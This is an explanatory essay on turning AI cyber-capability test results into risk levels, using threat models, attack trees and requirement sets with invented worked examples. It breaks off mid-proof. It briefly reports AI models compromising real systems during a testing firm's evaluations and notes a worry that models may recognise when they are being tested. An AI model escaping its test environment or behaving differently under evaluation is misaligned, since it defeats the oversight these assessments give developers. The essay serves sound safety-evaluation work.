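# Mapping AI capability measurements onto risk levels when a threat can be realised in several ways

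## How test results and threat models combine into a risk level

Developers of advanced AI systems test their models, or hire outside companies to test them, for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. They use the results to help assign each model a risk level, such as High or Critical. Each level requires the developer to take certain measures, such as closer monitoring or tighter limits on access. A test score shows only how well a model did on certain tasks. Whether that makes the model dangerous depends on who might use it, what defences they would face, and what else they would need to be able to do.

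In September 2026 the security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 52% on evasion, roughly the skill of staying unnoticed by security software, compared with 51% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That percentage alone does not show whether a hospital or a bank is at risk, because it contains no facts about the targets. Irregular used such facts when it judged that offensive use of the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", because the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, though it did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

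*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that an assessor also has to ask whether attackers would use the tool and how much damage they could do with it. Its case study covered language models used as assistants for cyber work. The models of early 2025 complied with most requests and were moderately accurate, but the paper still rated the risk as only moderate because their help gave attackers little practical advantage.

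### The basic terms

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, define most of the vocabulary. They use cybersecurity examples but expect the approach to apply to other dangerous capabilities.

A capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software. Gekker and colleagues distinguish capabilities, such as writing a procedure in a programming language, from knowledge, such as a historical detail. They define an evaluation as an assessment of a system's output in a specific context and under specific constraints. A capability evaluation assesses what the system can do on set tasks under controlled conditions.

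A threat model describes who could cause which harm with an AI system's help, or how the system could cause it by itself. One example is that people with no background in security start building automated attack tools. A risk scenario makes a threat model specific by naming targets, time frame and circumstances. For example, a talented developer uses language models to quickly write advanced ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and sells it to several criminals.

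A capability threshold is the level at which a capability becomes dangerous, meaning that it makes the threat more likely. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a decision maker who has to rule on the release of an AI system and fears that software developers without security training could use it to attack critical infrastructure. The decision maker cares only about the coming year, infrastructure in one jurisdiction, and insiders, meaning developers who already work there. Given those choices, general programming skill isn't worth testing, because the developers already have it, and neither is the ability to research the target from outside, because insiders already know it. That leaves the ability to write code that spreads through the network and does damage, for which Gekker and colleagues set the threshold at a 10% success rate. If the decision maker had feared outsiders instead,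 the ability to research the target might well have been worth testing too.

Gekker and colleagues describe risk thresholds as "specific capability levels that present unacceptable risks", which makes them hard to tell apart from capability thresholds. It is clearer to keep the term for a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. A capability threshold then serves as a practical stand-in, because evaluators can observe whether a system passes a test but can only estimate the chance of a disaster. Gekker and colleagues recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds because experts who look at the same results should be able to agree on whether a system has crossed one. This reason holds under either definition of "risk threshold".

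In developers' safety frameworks, a risk level is the class that a developer assigns to a system, with duties attached. For instance, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It then strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, isolated the model more strictly inside the company, and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it.

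### Two branches that meet

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a blog post from March 2025, describes how test results and threat models combine into a risk level. Irregular was called Pattern Labs until that year, and Gekker and colleagues wrote their paper there, so the definitions and the framework come from the same company. Irregular evaluates models for the companies that build them, and its *Introducing Frontier AI Security* lists work for OpenAI and Anthropic and a partnership with the UK government. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from three developers compromised real computer systems while running in Irregular's test environments.

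The framework has two branches. On the capability branch, evaluators run a system through tests of known difficulty, repeating each test several times because AI systems perform inconsistently. They summarise the results as a capability level, the difficulty at which the success rate falls to a chosen figure such as 10%. Irregular concedes that a single number loses information but defends it as practical for making decisions. This branch leaves out jailbreak testing (attempts to get round a model's refusals), so a capability level describes what the system can do, which may be more than a released product with working safeguards lets its users do.

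On the threat-modelling branch, analysts work out the level at which a capability becomes worrying in a specific scenario. The risk classification combines this branch with the testing branch by comparing that level with what the system can do. The comparison only works if testers and threat analysts define the capability in the same way and measure it on the same scale. If the testers measure "exploitation" on small practice programs and the threat analysts have well-defended servers in mind, their numbers can't be compared.

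### The any-one-set rule

The comparison would be trivial if there were only one threat and one necessary capability. Irregular observes that a threat can usually be realised through several combinations of capabilities, each with its own minimum requirements. Irregular says a system poses the risk "if it meets any one of these requirement sets".

A path is one way of realising a threat model from start to finish. Its requirement set lists the capabilities that the path needs, each with a minimum level. A system meets a requirement set only if it reaches every minimum, and a high result on one capability does not make up for a shortfall on another. If a threat model has several requirement sets, meeting any one of them is enough, however badly the system does on the rest.

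Irregular gives the example of AI agents that attack large corporate networks without human help. If a model can only spear-phish (write deceptive messages tailored to a particular person), Irregular considers that ability irrelevant to this threat. A good message may trick an employee into giving the agent access, but the agent cannot then carry out the rest of the attack. If the model also has even basic skill at exploitation (turning a software flaw into working access) and lateral movement (getting from one machine in a network to the next), Irregular considers the risk dramatically different. The same spear-phishing ability is now useful because the model can attempt the steps that follow it.

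The example shows the "and" inside a set but not the "or" between sets, and it does not state whether basic skill is enough to meet every minimum or only brings the system closer. The company's own list of cyber skills can supply the missing "or". Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* groups deceiving people and exploiting software flaws under one heading, because both are ways of gaining access to a system. An agent might therefore compromise a corporate network by first tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw, and then moving through the network. A model that is very bad at deception can still be dangerous if it can exploit software flaws.

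A different threat model can also reverse the conclusion about spear-phishing. Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024) tabulates attackers, from people with no technical skills up to nation states and AI systems acting alone, against the kinds of help an AI system could give them. For a group with niche expertise, such as a cybercrime organisation, one entry is spear-phishing at scale. The criminals already know what to do once they are inside, so spear-phishing, which was irrelevant to the autonomous attack, may be the only ability the model needs here. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* similarly criticises evaluations that look mainly at whether a model can finish an entire attack unaided, because they hide progress on the difficult steps, where AI help can already make attacks cheaper. Under the rule, a requirement set lists only what the system itself must contribute, so it gets shorter as skilled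 people take on more of the work.

At least one developer also defines a level so that either of two capabilities is enough to reach it. *Offense at Scale* summarises OpenAI's High level as covering a model that can develop working remote exploits for zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) against well-defended systems, or one that can meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions.

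### Two simpler rules

A simpler alternative is for a developer to set a cutoff on the score of one well-chosen test. This takes little effort and is easy to check, and it may give the right answer for a threat with a single path and a single difficult step. Gekker and colleagues themselves advise evaluators to prioritise the capabilities that matter most, such as those that are bottlenecks for attackers, but a bottleneck on one path may play no part in another. For the corporate-network threat, a cutoff on phishing skill would flag a model that can only phish and miss one that gets in through software flaws.

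A cutoff on an average takes every score into account, but it lets strength in one capability make up for weakness in another, which attacks do not allow. An agent that knows a network very well but cannot move through it is stuck, and changing the weights does not fix the average in general. Irregular had a similar problem when scoring the difficulty of test scenarios. *Introducing SOLVE+* describes its system, which rates six cyber capabilities separately and also combines the ratings into a total. Irregular warns there that two scenarios can have the same total but make very different demands. In an earlier notice of the system, it wrote that the single score "may be misleading".

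The any-one-set rule takes more work to apply, because evaluators must separately measure each capability that appears in any set and judge what every minimum should be. The list of paths must also be complete, because overlooking even one can lead evaluators to wrongly rule out the threat.

### What Irregular has left unpublished

The March 2025 post covers the rule and its example in three sentences and gives no requirement set, even for the corporate-network threat. Irregular says that formulating threat models in detail is outside the post's scope, and advises that each stakeholder needs threat models tailored to its own priorities. It leaves the mapping from capability levels to threat models and risk thresholds for future work.

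That work does not seem to have appeared. Irregular's *Publications* page lists nothing like it up to December 2025, and none of the research pages Irregular had online in June 2026 has a title that suggests it. The closest thing is probably Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* from December 2025, a set of tests in which a model has to carry out a multi-stage attack. Irregular builds the tests from attack trees, diagrams whose branches are different ways of reaching the attacker's goal, and marks the points on each tree with the capabilities they require. Anyone with such a tree could collect the requirements along each branch and get something close to a list of requirement sets. However, Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot learn the answers in training.

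SOLVE+ partly shows what a published set might look like. Its worked example scores a ten-step operation based on the known methods of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian intelligence. On a scale that normally runs from 0 to 10, lateral movement is the hardest step at 3.4, collecting and extracting data scores 3.0, and the whole operation scores 5.4. But the example covers one fixed sequence, with no alternative routes to the same harm, and its scores measure difficulty for people without assigning a risk level.

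*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), whose contributors came from SaferAI, Irregular and ten other organisations, connects test results to risk by another method. In its nine models, the help that attackers get from AI varies with benchmark performance. The models therefore estimate how much AI increases risk, rather than giving the yes or no that the any-one-set rule produces.

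An evaluator who wants to use the rule therefore has to build the requirement sets before testing starts. The evaluator first identifies the decision that the result will inform, chooses the threat models, and lists the paths by which each threat could come true. The evaluator then works out which capabilities each path needs and sets a minimum level for each capability. Gekker and colleagues want experts to argue about thresholds while they are designing the evaluation, because a dispute over what counts as dangerous is far more troublesome once the results are known. After testing, the evaluator checks whether the system meets every minimum in at least one set. If it does, the evaluator estimates how likely harm is along that path and how severe it would be, and then assigns the risk level under the developer's framework.

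## Choosing threat models and listing the paths to harm

An assessor's choices before any testing determine which capabilities the evaluators will measure and which dangers they could miss.

### Starting from the decision

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) treats analysis as a way of gathering information for a given decision. It describes an imaginary Professor Jones, a well-funded expert who pursues one fascinating question after another and still lacks the essential information when the decision is due. An AI assessor could make the same mistake by running whichever benchmarks are readily available.

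Gekker and colleagues advise asking at the outset whether the decision will rest only on the results, and whether experts will interpret them or an automatic system will turn them directly into a verdict. An automatic system probably needs a more complete list of paths, because no expert will be there to notice when a strange result matters.

In the example of insiders who might attack critical infrastructure, the limits on time and place remove only targets, such as nuclear plants in a state that has none. Once the assessor has decided who the attackers are, the assessor can remove the capabilities those people already have. Developers who work at the target, for instance, also know the basics of its infrastructure. Each capability removed this way depends on an assumption about the attackers, which the assessor should write down. If some of the insiders turn out to be remote contractors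 who have never seen most of the network, they may need the AI system's help to research it.

### Who attacks, and what the AI adds

Irregular's matrix of actors and kinds of help is a convenient place to start. In simplified wording, it looks like this:

| Actor | More expertise | More scale | Third-party tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technical skills | Doing harm once they have access | Learning that cyberattacks are an option | Access to today's most advanced capabilities |
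| Technical, but no security expert | Running a whole attack | Learning that cyberattacks are an option | Automated attack tool |
| Niche expert, such as a crime group | Attacking well-defended targets | Mass spear-phishing and other cybercrime | Automated attack tool |
| Cybersecurity expert | Running a long, covert campaign | Finding and ranking targets | Automated attack tool |
| Nation state | Entirely new kinds of attack | Vastly more covert campaigns | Automated attack tool |
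| AI model by itself | Improving itself | Replicating itself | (empty) |

Each cell is a rough threat model, and neighbouring cells can require quite different tests. A cybersecurity expert who wants help running a covert campaign needs a system that can stay hidden for a long time. If the expert only wants help choosing targets, the system needs to be good at research and may never interact with a victim's network.

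The matrix has no column for the target, so an assessor has to add a target to turn a threat model into a scenario. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) list every combination of actor, target and type of attack. For cyberattacks, they take the actors from a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states, and the targets from government lists of critical sectors. This gives 560 combinations, too many to study one by one. They keep combinations that past attacks show to be common and drop implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence sites. They also make sure the remaining scenarios cover the different ways AI could help, including by making previously impossible attacks possible.

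That last check matters because the other filters favour attacks like those already seen. An attack that only became feasible with AI has no track record and may look implausible, so it would be among the first excluded. Murray and colleagues have cyber experts review the selection, but the experts also have little evidence about new kinds of attack.

Some threats have no attacker, which is why Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers the term "risk modeling". A matrix of actors would leave out one of Chin's cases, a gradual loss of human control in which AI systems displace human workers until people can no longer support themselves.

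### Naming the capabilities

Once the assessor has a scenario, they need consistent names for what the AI system would have to do. Irregular's taxonomy of cyber skills has five main headings: researching the target, building malicious software, using tools to reach routine goals inside a system, staying hidden, and gaining access through software flaws or deception.

The taxonomy separates a capability from the domain in which someone uses it. Reconnaissance, for example, can mean researching a company from public sources before an attack or mapping its network from a machine inside, and these tasks have little in common. Finding flaws in a website from outside also differs from finding them on an office computer whose software the attacker knows. Each entry in a requirement set should therefore name both the capability and the domain, as in "reconnaissance inside a corporate network". Otherwise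 a good result in one domain could count towards a path to harm that depends on another.

Irregular leaves out skills that aren't specific to cybersecurity, such as general coding and planning and coordinating long tasks. It still monitors planning in its evaluations, and notes that weak planning commonly holds AI systems back. An AI system that attacks on its own presumably needs planning on every path, so an assessor who used only the five headings would miss a requirement. Irregular also presents everything below the main headings only as examples.

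A separate list covers what Irregular calls cyber-strengths, which are rare advantages such as access to a major software company's internal code or the ability to break common encryption. These deserve their own check because one might let an attacker skip steps that every ordinary path requires.

### Attack trees and fault trees

Security analysts often draw the paths as a tree. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of achieving it underneath, then breaks each of those down further. In his example, a burglar who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for a faulty installation. These are alternatives, so they go under an OR node, which requires only one of its branches. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which works only if the burglar listens in and the owner says the combination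 aloud. Those two steps go under an AND node, which requires all of its branches.

The analyst then marks each step at the bottom of the tree as possible or impossible and works upwards. An OR node is possible if any of its branches is possible, and an AND node is possible only if all of its branches are. In Schneier's example, this leaves two possible attacks, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. The any-one-set rule is the same calculation, with "the system reaches the minimum level" in place of "possible".

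Schneier also puts prices on the steps. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the safe's owner pays that person enough that a bribe would have to be $80,000, the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to make threats. Defending one path raises the cost of the cheapest attack only as far as the cost of the next cheapest path.

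Engineers had already used a similar diagram, the fault tree, for years. A fault tree starts from an accident, called the top event, such as an airliner crash, and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Vesely and colleagues warn that too general a top event makes the analysis unmanageable, while too specific a one makes it too narrow. "AI causes cyber harm" would be too general for most purposes, and "the model exploits one particular flaw at one particular bank" would be too specific.

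To find mistakes in a tree, an analyst can check that everything under an OR node is a more specific version of the event above it. For example, "someone closed the valve by mistake" is one version of "the valve is closed". If a branch is instead a partial cause of the event above, the analyst has probably left out an AND node. A diamond marks an event that the analyst has chosen not to break down further, because it matters too little or because the information isn't available, so readers can see where the analysis stopped.

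### A small tree for a network intrusion

The threat from the previous section, an AI agent that attacks a corporate network without human help, might give the following tree if the goal is theft:

- **Steal data from a company's network** (needs all three)
  - **Gain access to the network** (needs either one)
    - Deceive an employee
    - Exploit a software flaw
  - **Move through the network to the machine that holds the data**
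  - **Get the data out before defenders stop it**

Mauw and Oostdijk (2005), in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, give such drawings an exact meaning. An attack is a collection of bottom-level steps, and a tree stands for the set of all attacks it allows. An OR node pools the attacks of its branches. An AND node takes one attack from every branch and joins them, in every possible combination. Here, "gain access" allows two attacks and each of the other branches allows one:

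{deceive}, {exploit} combined with {move} and {get data out}

= {deceive, move, get data out}, {exploit, move, get data out}

The tree therefore has 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 paths. If there were also two ways to reach the data, it would have four.

Two analysts may draw trees of different shapes for the same threat. Mauw and Oostdijk prove that trees with the same set of attacks can always be turned into one another by applying two rules, forwards or in reverse. One rule merges an AND node into the AND node above it, and the other splits an AND node into one copy for each alternative. The analysts therefore only need to compare their lists of paths to find out whether they disagree about anything that matters.

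The lists leave out the order of the steps. This is usually harmless, but in the example, how hard one step is may depend on the step before it. An agent that deceives an employee may start with that employee's account, while one that exploits a flaw may start on a server. Moving through the network could be much harder from one starting point than from the other. Vesely and colleagues write this dependence into the event, as in "B, given that A has occurred". The tree above would then need two versions of "move through the network", one for each way in.

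A step is also broader than a single capability. Moving through a network, for example, takes reconnaissance from the inside, skill with tools and some ability to stay hidden. The assessor still has to translate each step into capabilities and set a minimum level for each.

### Where the paths come from

The strongest evidence that a path works is that someone has already used it. Murray and colleagues cite work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to select typical cyberattacks. There is much less evidence of this kind for biological weapons. Chin draws a historical parallel with the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. The sender already had the expertise and advanced laboratory equipment, so we can learn little from the case about what someone without them could do with AI.

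Incident reporting is also selective, and reports often lack detail on the tools or capabilities involved, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. The common databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part.

MITRE ATT&CK, the best-known catalogue in cybersecurity, sorts real attackers' techniques by stage of attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses it to divide attacks into steps. A catalogue helps an analyst notice a missing stage, but the analyst still has to combine the steps into paths. Jackson and colleagues add that security frameworks of this kind are built on the assumption that attackers are human and their methods fairly stable, and don't cover AI systems that attack by themselves.

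Experts can fill some of these gaps. Murray and colleagues had a domain expert review each scenario in full. They tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and a wrong number is easier to spot than a missing branch. In *Fault trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people reading these diagrams were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". People also judged a branch more important when it was presented as two. It would therefore be wise to ask experts for their own lists of paths before showing them the tree.

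Systematic pathway modelling relies less on what anyone happens to remember. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) sort the features of an AI system and its surroundings into four groups: capabilities, specialist knowledge, "affordances" such as internet access, and the areas of life where harm could occur. The assessor takes one feature at a time, holds the others fixed, and asks what would become possible if that feature reached the highest plausible level for the system. The assessor then looks at pairs, because two features may be dangerous only together. Some dangers require three features. For example, strong reasoning, detailed security knowledge and privileged access to a computer system could together allow sophisticated attack planning that would not be possible with only two of them. The method doesn't examine every group of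 three because there are too many.

Some analysts trace the paths between capabilities and harms in both directions. Working forwards from a capability can reveal harms that nobody had considered, and working backwards from a harm keeps the analysis tied to outcomes that matter. Murray and colleagues consider the method systematic but worry that it produces too many scenarios to choose from.

Chin's pathways are far simpler, with a single chain of events for each risk. In the biological case, a developer releases a design tool, and a malicious actor uses it to help design, produce and release a harmful agent. Such chains are easy to read and help a regulator see where safeguards could go. Chin acknowledges that other plausible scenarios may be missing. This is a serious limitation for the any-one-set rule, because a single chain contains no alternatives.

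*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends that a scenario include the safeguards along the way and whether each one holds. Analysts can easily forget this when they think only about what the AI system can do. A sensible procedure is probably to build the tree backwards from the harm, check it against a catalogue and past incidents, and then work forwards from the system's strongest capabilities to look for missing routes.

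### How finely to divide the steps

An assessor could list "exploit a software flaw" as one step or split it into a dozen. Gekker and colleagues make a similar point about the ability to find flaws, which an assessor could treat as one capability or divide by type of flaw. They suggest choosing whichever division makes testing efficient and suits the decision being made.

Murray and colleagues describe a trade-off in dividing an attack into smaller steps. Smaller steps are easier to estimate, match the narrow tasks in most benchmarks and show which part of an attack matters most. But an expert who judges whether a state could break into a network implicitly allows for many ways in, and a list of specific methods that replaces this judgement "will inevitably miss some real-world possibilities". Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing when an expert can estimate a step. They also leave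 out steps that are useful but not essential, and keep a step whole if choosing its parts would introduce more error than it removed.

Leaving out steps that are useful but not necessary is especially important under the any-one-set rule, because every extra requirement makes a set harder to meet. For example, an analyst might list "write custom malicious software" as necessary for moving through a network, although attackers can often do this with the ordinary administrative tools they find there. The analyst would then wrongly conclude that a model that is bad at writing malicious software but good with those tools could not complete the path.

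Using steps that are too broad can also hide a danger. A model might be excellent at exploiting websites but poor at exploiting anything else. If the assessor measures exploitation as one capability, the model may get a middling level that falls below the path's minimum, even though the path requires only a vulnerable website. It seems reasonable to split a step when a system could be good at one part and bad at another, some path depends on the difference, and evaluators can test the parts separately.

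### Paths that nobody listed

Even a careful analyst may leave out the path that an attacker eventually takes. The small tree above, for example, omits that an agent could also get in through a supplier whose software the company trusts. Adding a branch for this under "gain access" creates a third path. Without that branch, an assessor could clear a model that can take this path.

Leaving a path off the list affects only the conclusion that no path is open, because that conclusion depends on the list being complete. If a system meets a well-founded set of requirements for one path, that path is open even if the analyst missed others.

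Nuclear engineers have long known that a risk calculation can be far too low if it leaves out some of the ways a system can fail. Vesely and colleagues write that when a calculation gives an extremely low figure, the system will fail "in a way not considered". In their example, each fault under study has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The designers add a backup, so that two such faults must coincide, and the calculated risk drops to 1 in a million. But faults left out of the analysis have a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and these now dominate the risk. The designers therefore believe the system is a hundred times safer than it is.

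Listing the paths to harm is harder when AI is involved. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can largely foresee how a pump or a valve will fail, while an AI system can discover a route they didn't list. A more capable system can presumably find more of these routes, so a list that was good enough for one model may be too short for its successor.

One way to handle an incomplete list is to keep revising it. Gekker and colleagues accept that listing every threat model in advance is often unfeasible and recommend refining the list as the evaluations develop. Schneier suggests passing an attack tree to other people, who add whatever they think of, perhaps over several months. Revision works well for paths that somebody already knows about or that have turned up in an incident. But developers can't rely on it to catch a path before its first use, and they may be unwilling to delay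 a release for several months.

Another option is to add a catch-all test. Evaluators give the system the goal, such as stealing a file from a realistic simulated network, and let it choose the route. If it succeeds, they treat the threat as achievable against targets of that kind, whether or not the route was on their list. Jackson and colleagues welcome the move towards such open-ended tests, including the simulated networks of the UK's AI Security Institute. A success is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone having listed the right routes, but a failure is weaker evidence because the system can use only routes that exist in the simulation. For example, a network with no suppliers and no employees to deceive can't be used to test attacks through either. Participants in the workshop also worried that models may recognise when they are being tested. Testing an AI system working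 alone doesn't establish what skilled people could do with its help, and nobody could responsibly run the whole sequence for biological weapons.

Assessors can also build in a safety margin. Wisakanto and colleagues call for an ample buffer to allow for risks that nobody has foreseen. The assessor could treat a path as open when the system comes close to the minimum levels. This helps only if the forgotten path needs the same capabilities as a listed one, at a slightly lower level. If the analyst had left deception out of the small tree, no margin on exploitation would have flagged a model that deceives people well but exploits flaws badly. Wide margins also produce false alarms, which can hold back a useful system.

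The catch-all test is probably the most valuable of these measures for cyberattacks by an AI system acting alone, because it can reveal an unlisted path before anyone uses it. For biological threats, and for attacks by people working with AI, assessors have to rely more on revision and margins. In either case, assessors should word a negative verdict as "the system cannot complete any of the listed paths" and attach the list, marking every branch left undeveloped.

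## Turning paths into sets of minimum requirements

The assessor's list describes each path in words, such as "trick an employee, move through the network and get the data out", while test results come as levels. To compare the two, the assessor restates each path as a requirement set.

### The rule, with an invented example

Suppose an AI agent might steal data from a company's network without human help. Four capabilities matter, each on a scale from 0 to 10: exploiting software flaws (V, for vulnerabilities), social engineering, which means deceiving people (S), lateral movement from one machine to the next (L), and evasion of security software (E). Analysts have found three paths, with these invented minimum levels:

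| Path | V | S | L | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: break in and work quietly | 6 | – | 5 | 4 |
| B: trick an employee | – | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| C: break in and leave fast | 8 | – | 7 | – |

Path B requires more evasion than path A because the agent starts on an employee's computer, which security software watches closely. On path C the agent doesn't hide, so it has to finish before the defenders react. This means it must be better at breaking in and moving around.

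To state the any-one-set rule exactly, write cⱼ for the system's level in capability j and rᵢⱼ for the level that path i requires, or 0 if the path doesn't need that capability. The system poses the risk if

there is at least one path i such that cⱼ ≥ rᵢⱼ for every capability j.

Here are three invented systems to try it on:

| System | V | S | L | E | Average | Open paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
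| X | 5 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4.75 | none |
| Y | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4.75 | B |
| Z | 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4.25 | none |

System X is like the model in Irregular's example that can only spear-phish. It is very good at deceiving people, but its lateral movement is too weak for any of the paths. System Y exactly meets every minimum on path B, though it isn't outstanding at anything. X and Y would get the same result from a cutoff on the average score.

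System Z has enough exploitation and lateral movement for path A but falls one level short on evasion. Path C requires no evasion, but an agent can skip evasion only if it is as fast as path C requires, and Z isn't. All the minimums must therefore come from the same path. An assessor who checked one capability at a time might combine path A's minimums for exploitation and lateral movement with path C's lack of an evasion requirement, and wrongly conclude that Z had everything it needed.

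Researchers in other fields use the same rule. *A note on knowledge structures delineated by fuzzy skill multimaps* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses it to model what students know. A student can solve a problem if they reach every skill level in at least one of the combinations that are enough to solve it. In marketing, *Unstructured Direct Elicitation of Decision Rules* (Ding, Hauser and colleagues, 2010) describes shoppers who consider a product if it reaches the minimum level on every feature in at least one of several groups.

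### From a tree to requirement sets

To find a path's minimum requirements, the assessor takes the highest level of each capability that any step requires. Suppose that on path A, exploiting the flaw requires V6 (level 6 in exploitation), moving through the network requires L5 and E4, and getting the data out requires E3. Path A then requires V6, L5 and E4. This method assumes that a system able to hide during the hardest step can hide during all of them. Staying hidden for a month may be harder than hiding during any single step, in which case the assessor should set a higher E level for the path as a whole.

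If the paths are still in a tree, the assessor first has to expand it. The small tree for a network intrusion gave only two paths, but the number grows quickly as stages are added. An attack with three stages and four options at each has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 paths, and one with five such stages has 1,024. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) mentions large fault trees that expand into more than a million combinations.

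Many of these combinations are redundant. The assessor can drop a requirement set if another set requires no more on any capability. Suppose path D requires V6, S3, L5 and E4, because the agent first writes to an employee to find out which software the company uses. Any system that can complete path D can also complete path A, so dropping D doesn't change any verdict. Path C has to stay because it requires less evasion than path A, although it requires more of everything else.

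Looking for redundancy is quickest before the tree is expanded. If one of the four options at a stage is at least as demanding as another on every capability, the assessor can remove it and eliminate 16 of the 64 paths. This works only if the choice at that stage doesn't affect how hard the other stages are. The assessor should also record what they removed, because if experts later decide that path A requires V7, for example, path D will no longer be redundant.

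The sets that remain after this pruning correspond to the minimal cut sets of fault tree analysis, which are the smallest combinations of faults that cause an accident. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) similarly represents an attack tree by its minimal attacks, which would fail if the attacker left out any step.

These definitions treat each fault or step as something that either happens or doesn't. Pascual-Ortigosa and Sáenz-de-Cabezón (2026), in *Algebraic and topological tools for the analysis of domination theory*, work with machines whose parts have several levels of performance. They define a minimal path vector as a list of levels, one for each part, that is just enough for the machine to perform at a given level, so that lowering any of them would make the list insufficient. If we replace parts with capabilities, this is a minimal requirement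 set. Each level of machine performance has its own minimal path vectors, and an assessor could likewise keep separate minimal requirement sets for serious and catastrophic harm.

If each capability is rated only as good enough or not, six capabilities allow at most 20 minimal sets, according to *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023), a dissertation on rules that sort options by the criteria they pass. Four capabilities, each scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10, allow at most 891. A real list would presumably be far shorter.

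Fault tree software often shortens a list further by discarding very unlikely combinations. This makes sense for estimating the total probability of an accident, because the discarded combinations add almost nothing to it. But under the any-one-set rule, removing an unlikely path can change the verdict, because a system may meet the requirements of that path and no other.

NASA advises analysts to check a fault tree by starting with the smallest cut sets and asking whether each would cause the accident. The same check is useful here, because a set with few requirements can flag many systems. Path C lists only two capabilities, so an expert should ask whether an agent with V8 and L7 could succeed without hiding at all.

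As another check, the assessor can set a pass mark for each capability and then ask an expert which combinations would be enough, without showing them the tree. One answer often settles several others, because adding a capability to a sufficient combination leaves it sufficient. Ersek Uyanık describes a way of choosing the questions that needs at most 35 for six criteria, although there are 64 possible combinations. She considers this close to the limit of a person's patience.

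### Causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient

The philosopher J. L. Mackie described the same structure in everyday talk about causes. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), he imagines experts blaming a house fire on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler in the right place. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

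Exploitation at V6 is an INUS condition for the data theft. Path A requires it, but it isn't enough by itself, and an agent can steal the data without it by taking path B. A developer can therefore be right that a model's hacking skill alone "isn't enough to cause harm" even when the model's combined capabilities are enough.

An INUS condition can also be necessary overall if it appears in every sufficient combination. All three paths in the example require at least L5, so a system with weaker lateral movement cannot complete any of them. (Lateral movement by itself is therefore a blocking set, a group of capabilities such that weakness in all of them closes every listed path.)

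Mackie's combinations can include the absence of something, such as a sprinkler. A requirement set contains only minimum levels for the AI system, so missing defences have to be described in the risk scenario. The minimum levels then depend on that scenario. For example, if a company installs better monitoring, path A may require a higher level of evasion.

Mackie also says that the result requires at least one of the listed sufficient combinations, provided that results of this kind don't happen without a sufficient cause and the list is complete. An assessor's list of paths must be complete too.

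### Why no weighted sum can replace the rule

A weighted sum multiplies each level by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a cutoff. An average, which is a weighted sum with equal weights, fails to separate X from Y. The example proves that no other weights work either, including a large one for lateral movement.

Take one system that just meets path A and another that just meets path B, and suppose that each has nothing to spare. Then take the system halfway between them:

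| System | V | S | L | E | Open paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just meets A | 6 | 0 | 5 | 4 | A |
| Just meets B | 0 | 5 | 5 | 6 | B |
| Halfway | 3 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | none |

The halfway system exploits flaws too poorly for paths A and C and deceives people too poorly for path B. But whatever the weights are, its total is exactly halfway between the totals of the other two. If both of those reach the cutoff, the halfway total must reach it as well. Any weighted sum that flags the two dangerous systems therefore also flags a system that can't complete any path. If the developer raises the cutoff to clear that system, at least one of the dangerous systems gets through. (If the levels have to be whole numbers, the proof still works with S6 for the second system, which puts the halfway system at S3.)

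The developer might instead award points for each level, with a big jump at V8, say, because that is where path C begins. This avoids the halfway argument, because the points no longer rise evenly. It still doesn't work. Consider these four systems:

| System | V | S | L | E | Open paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just meets C | 8 | 0 | 7 | 0 | C |
| Just meets B | 0 | 5 | 5 | 6 | B |
| First mixture | 8 | 5 | 5 | 0 | none |
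| Second mixture | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 | none |

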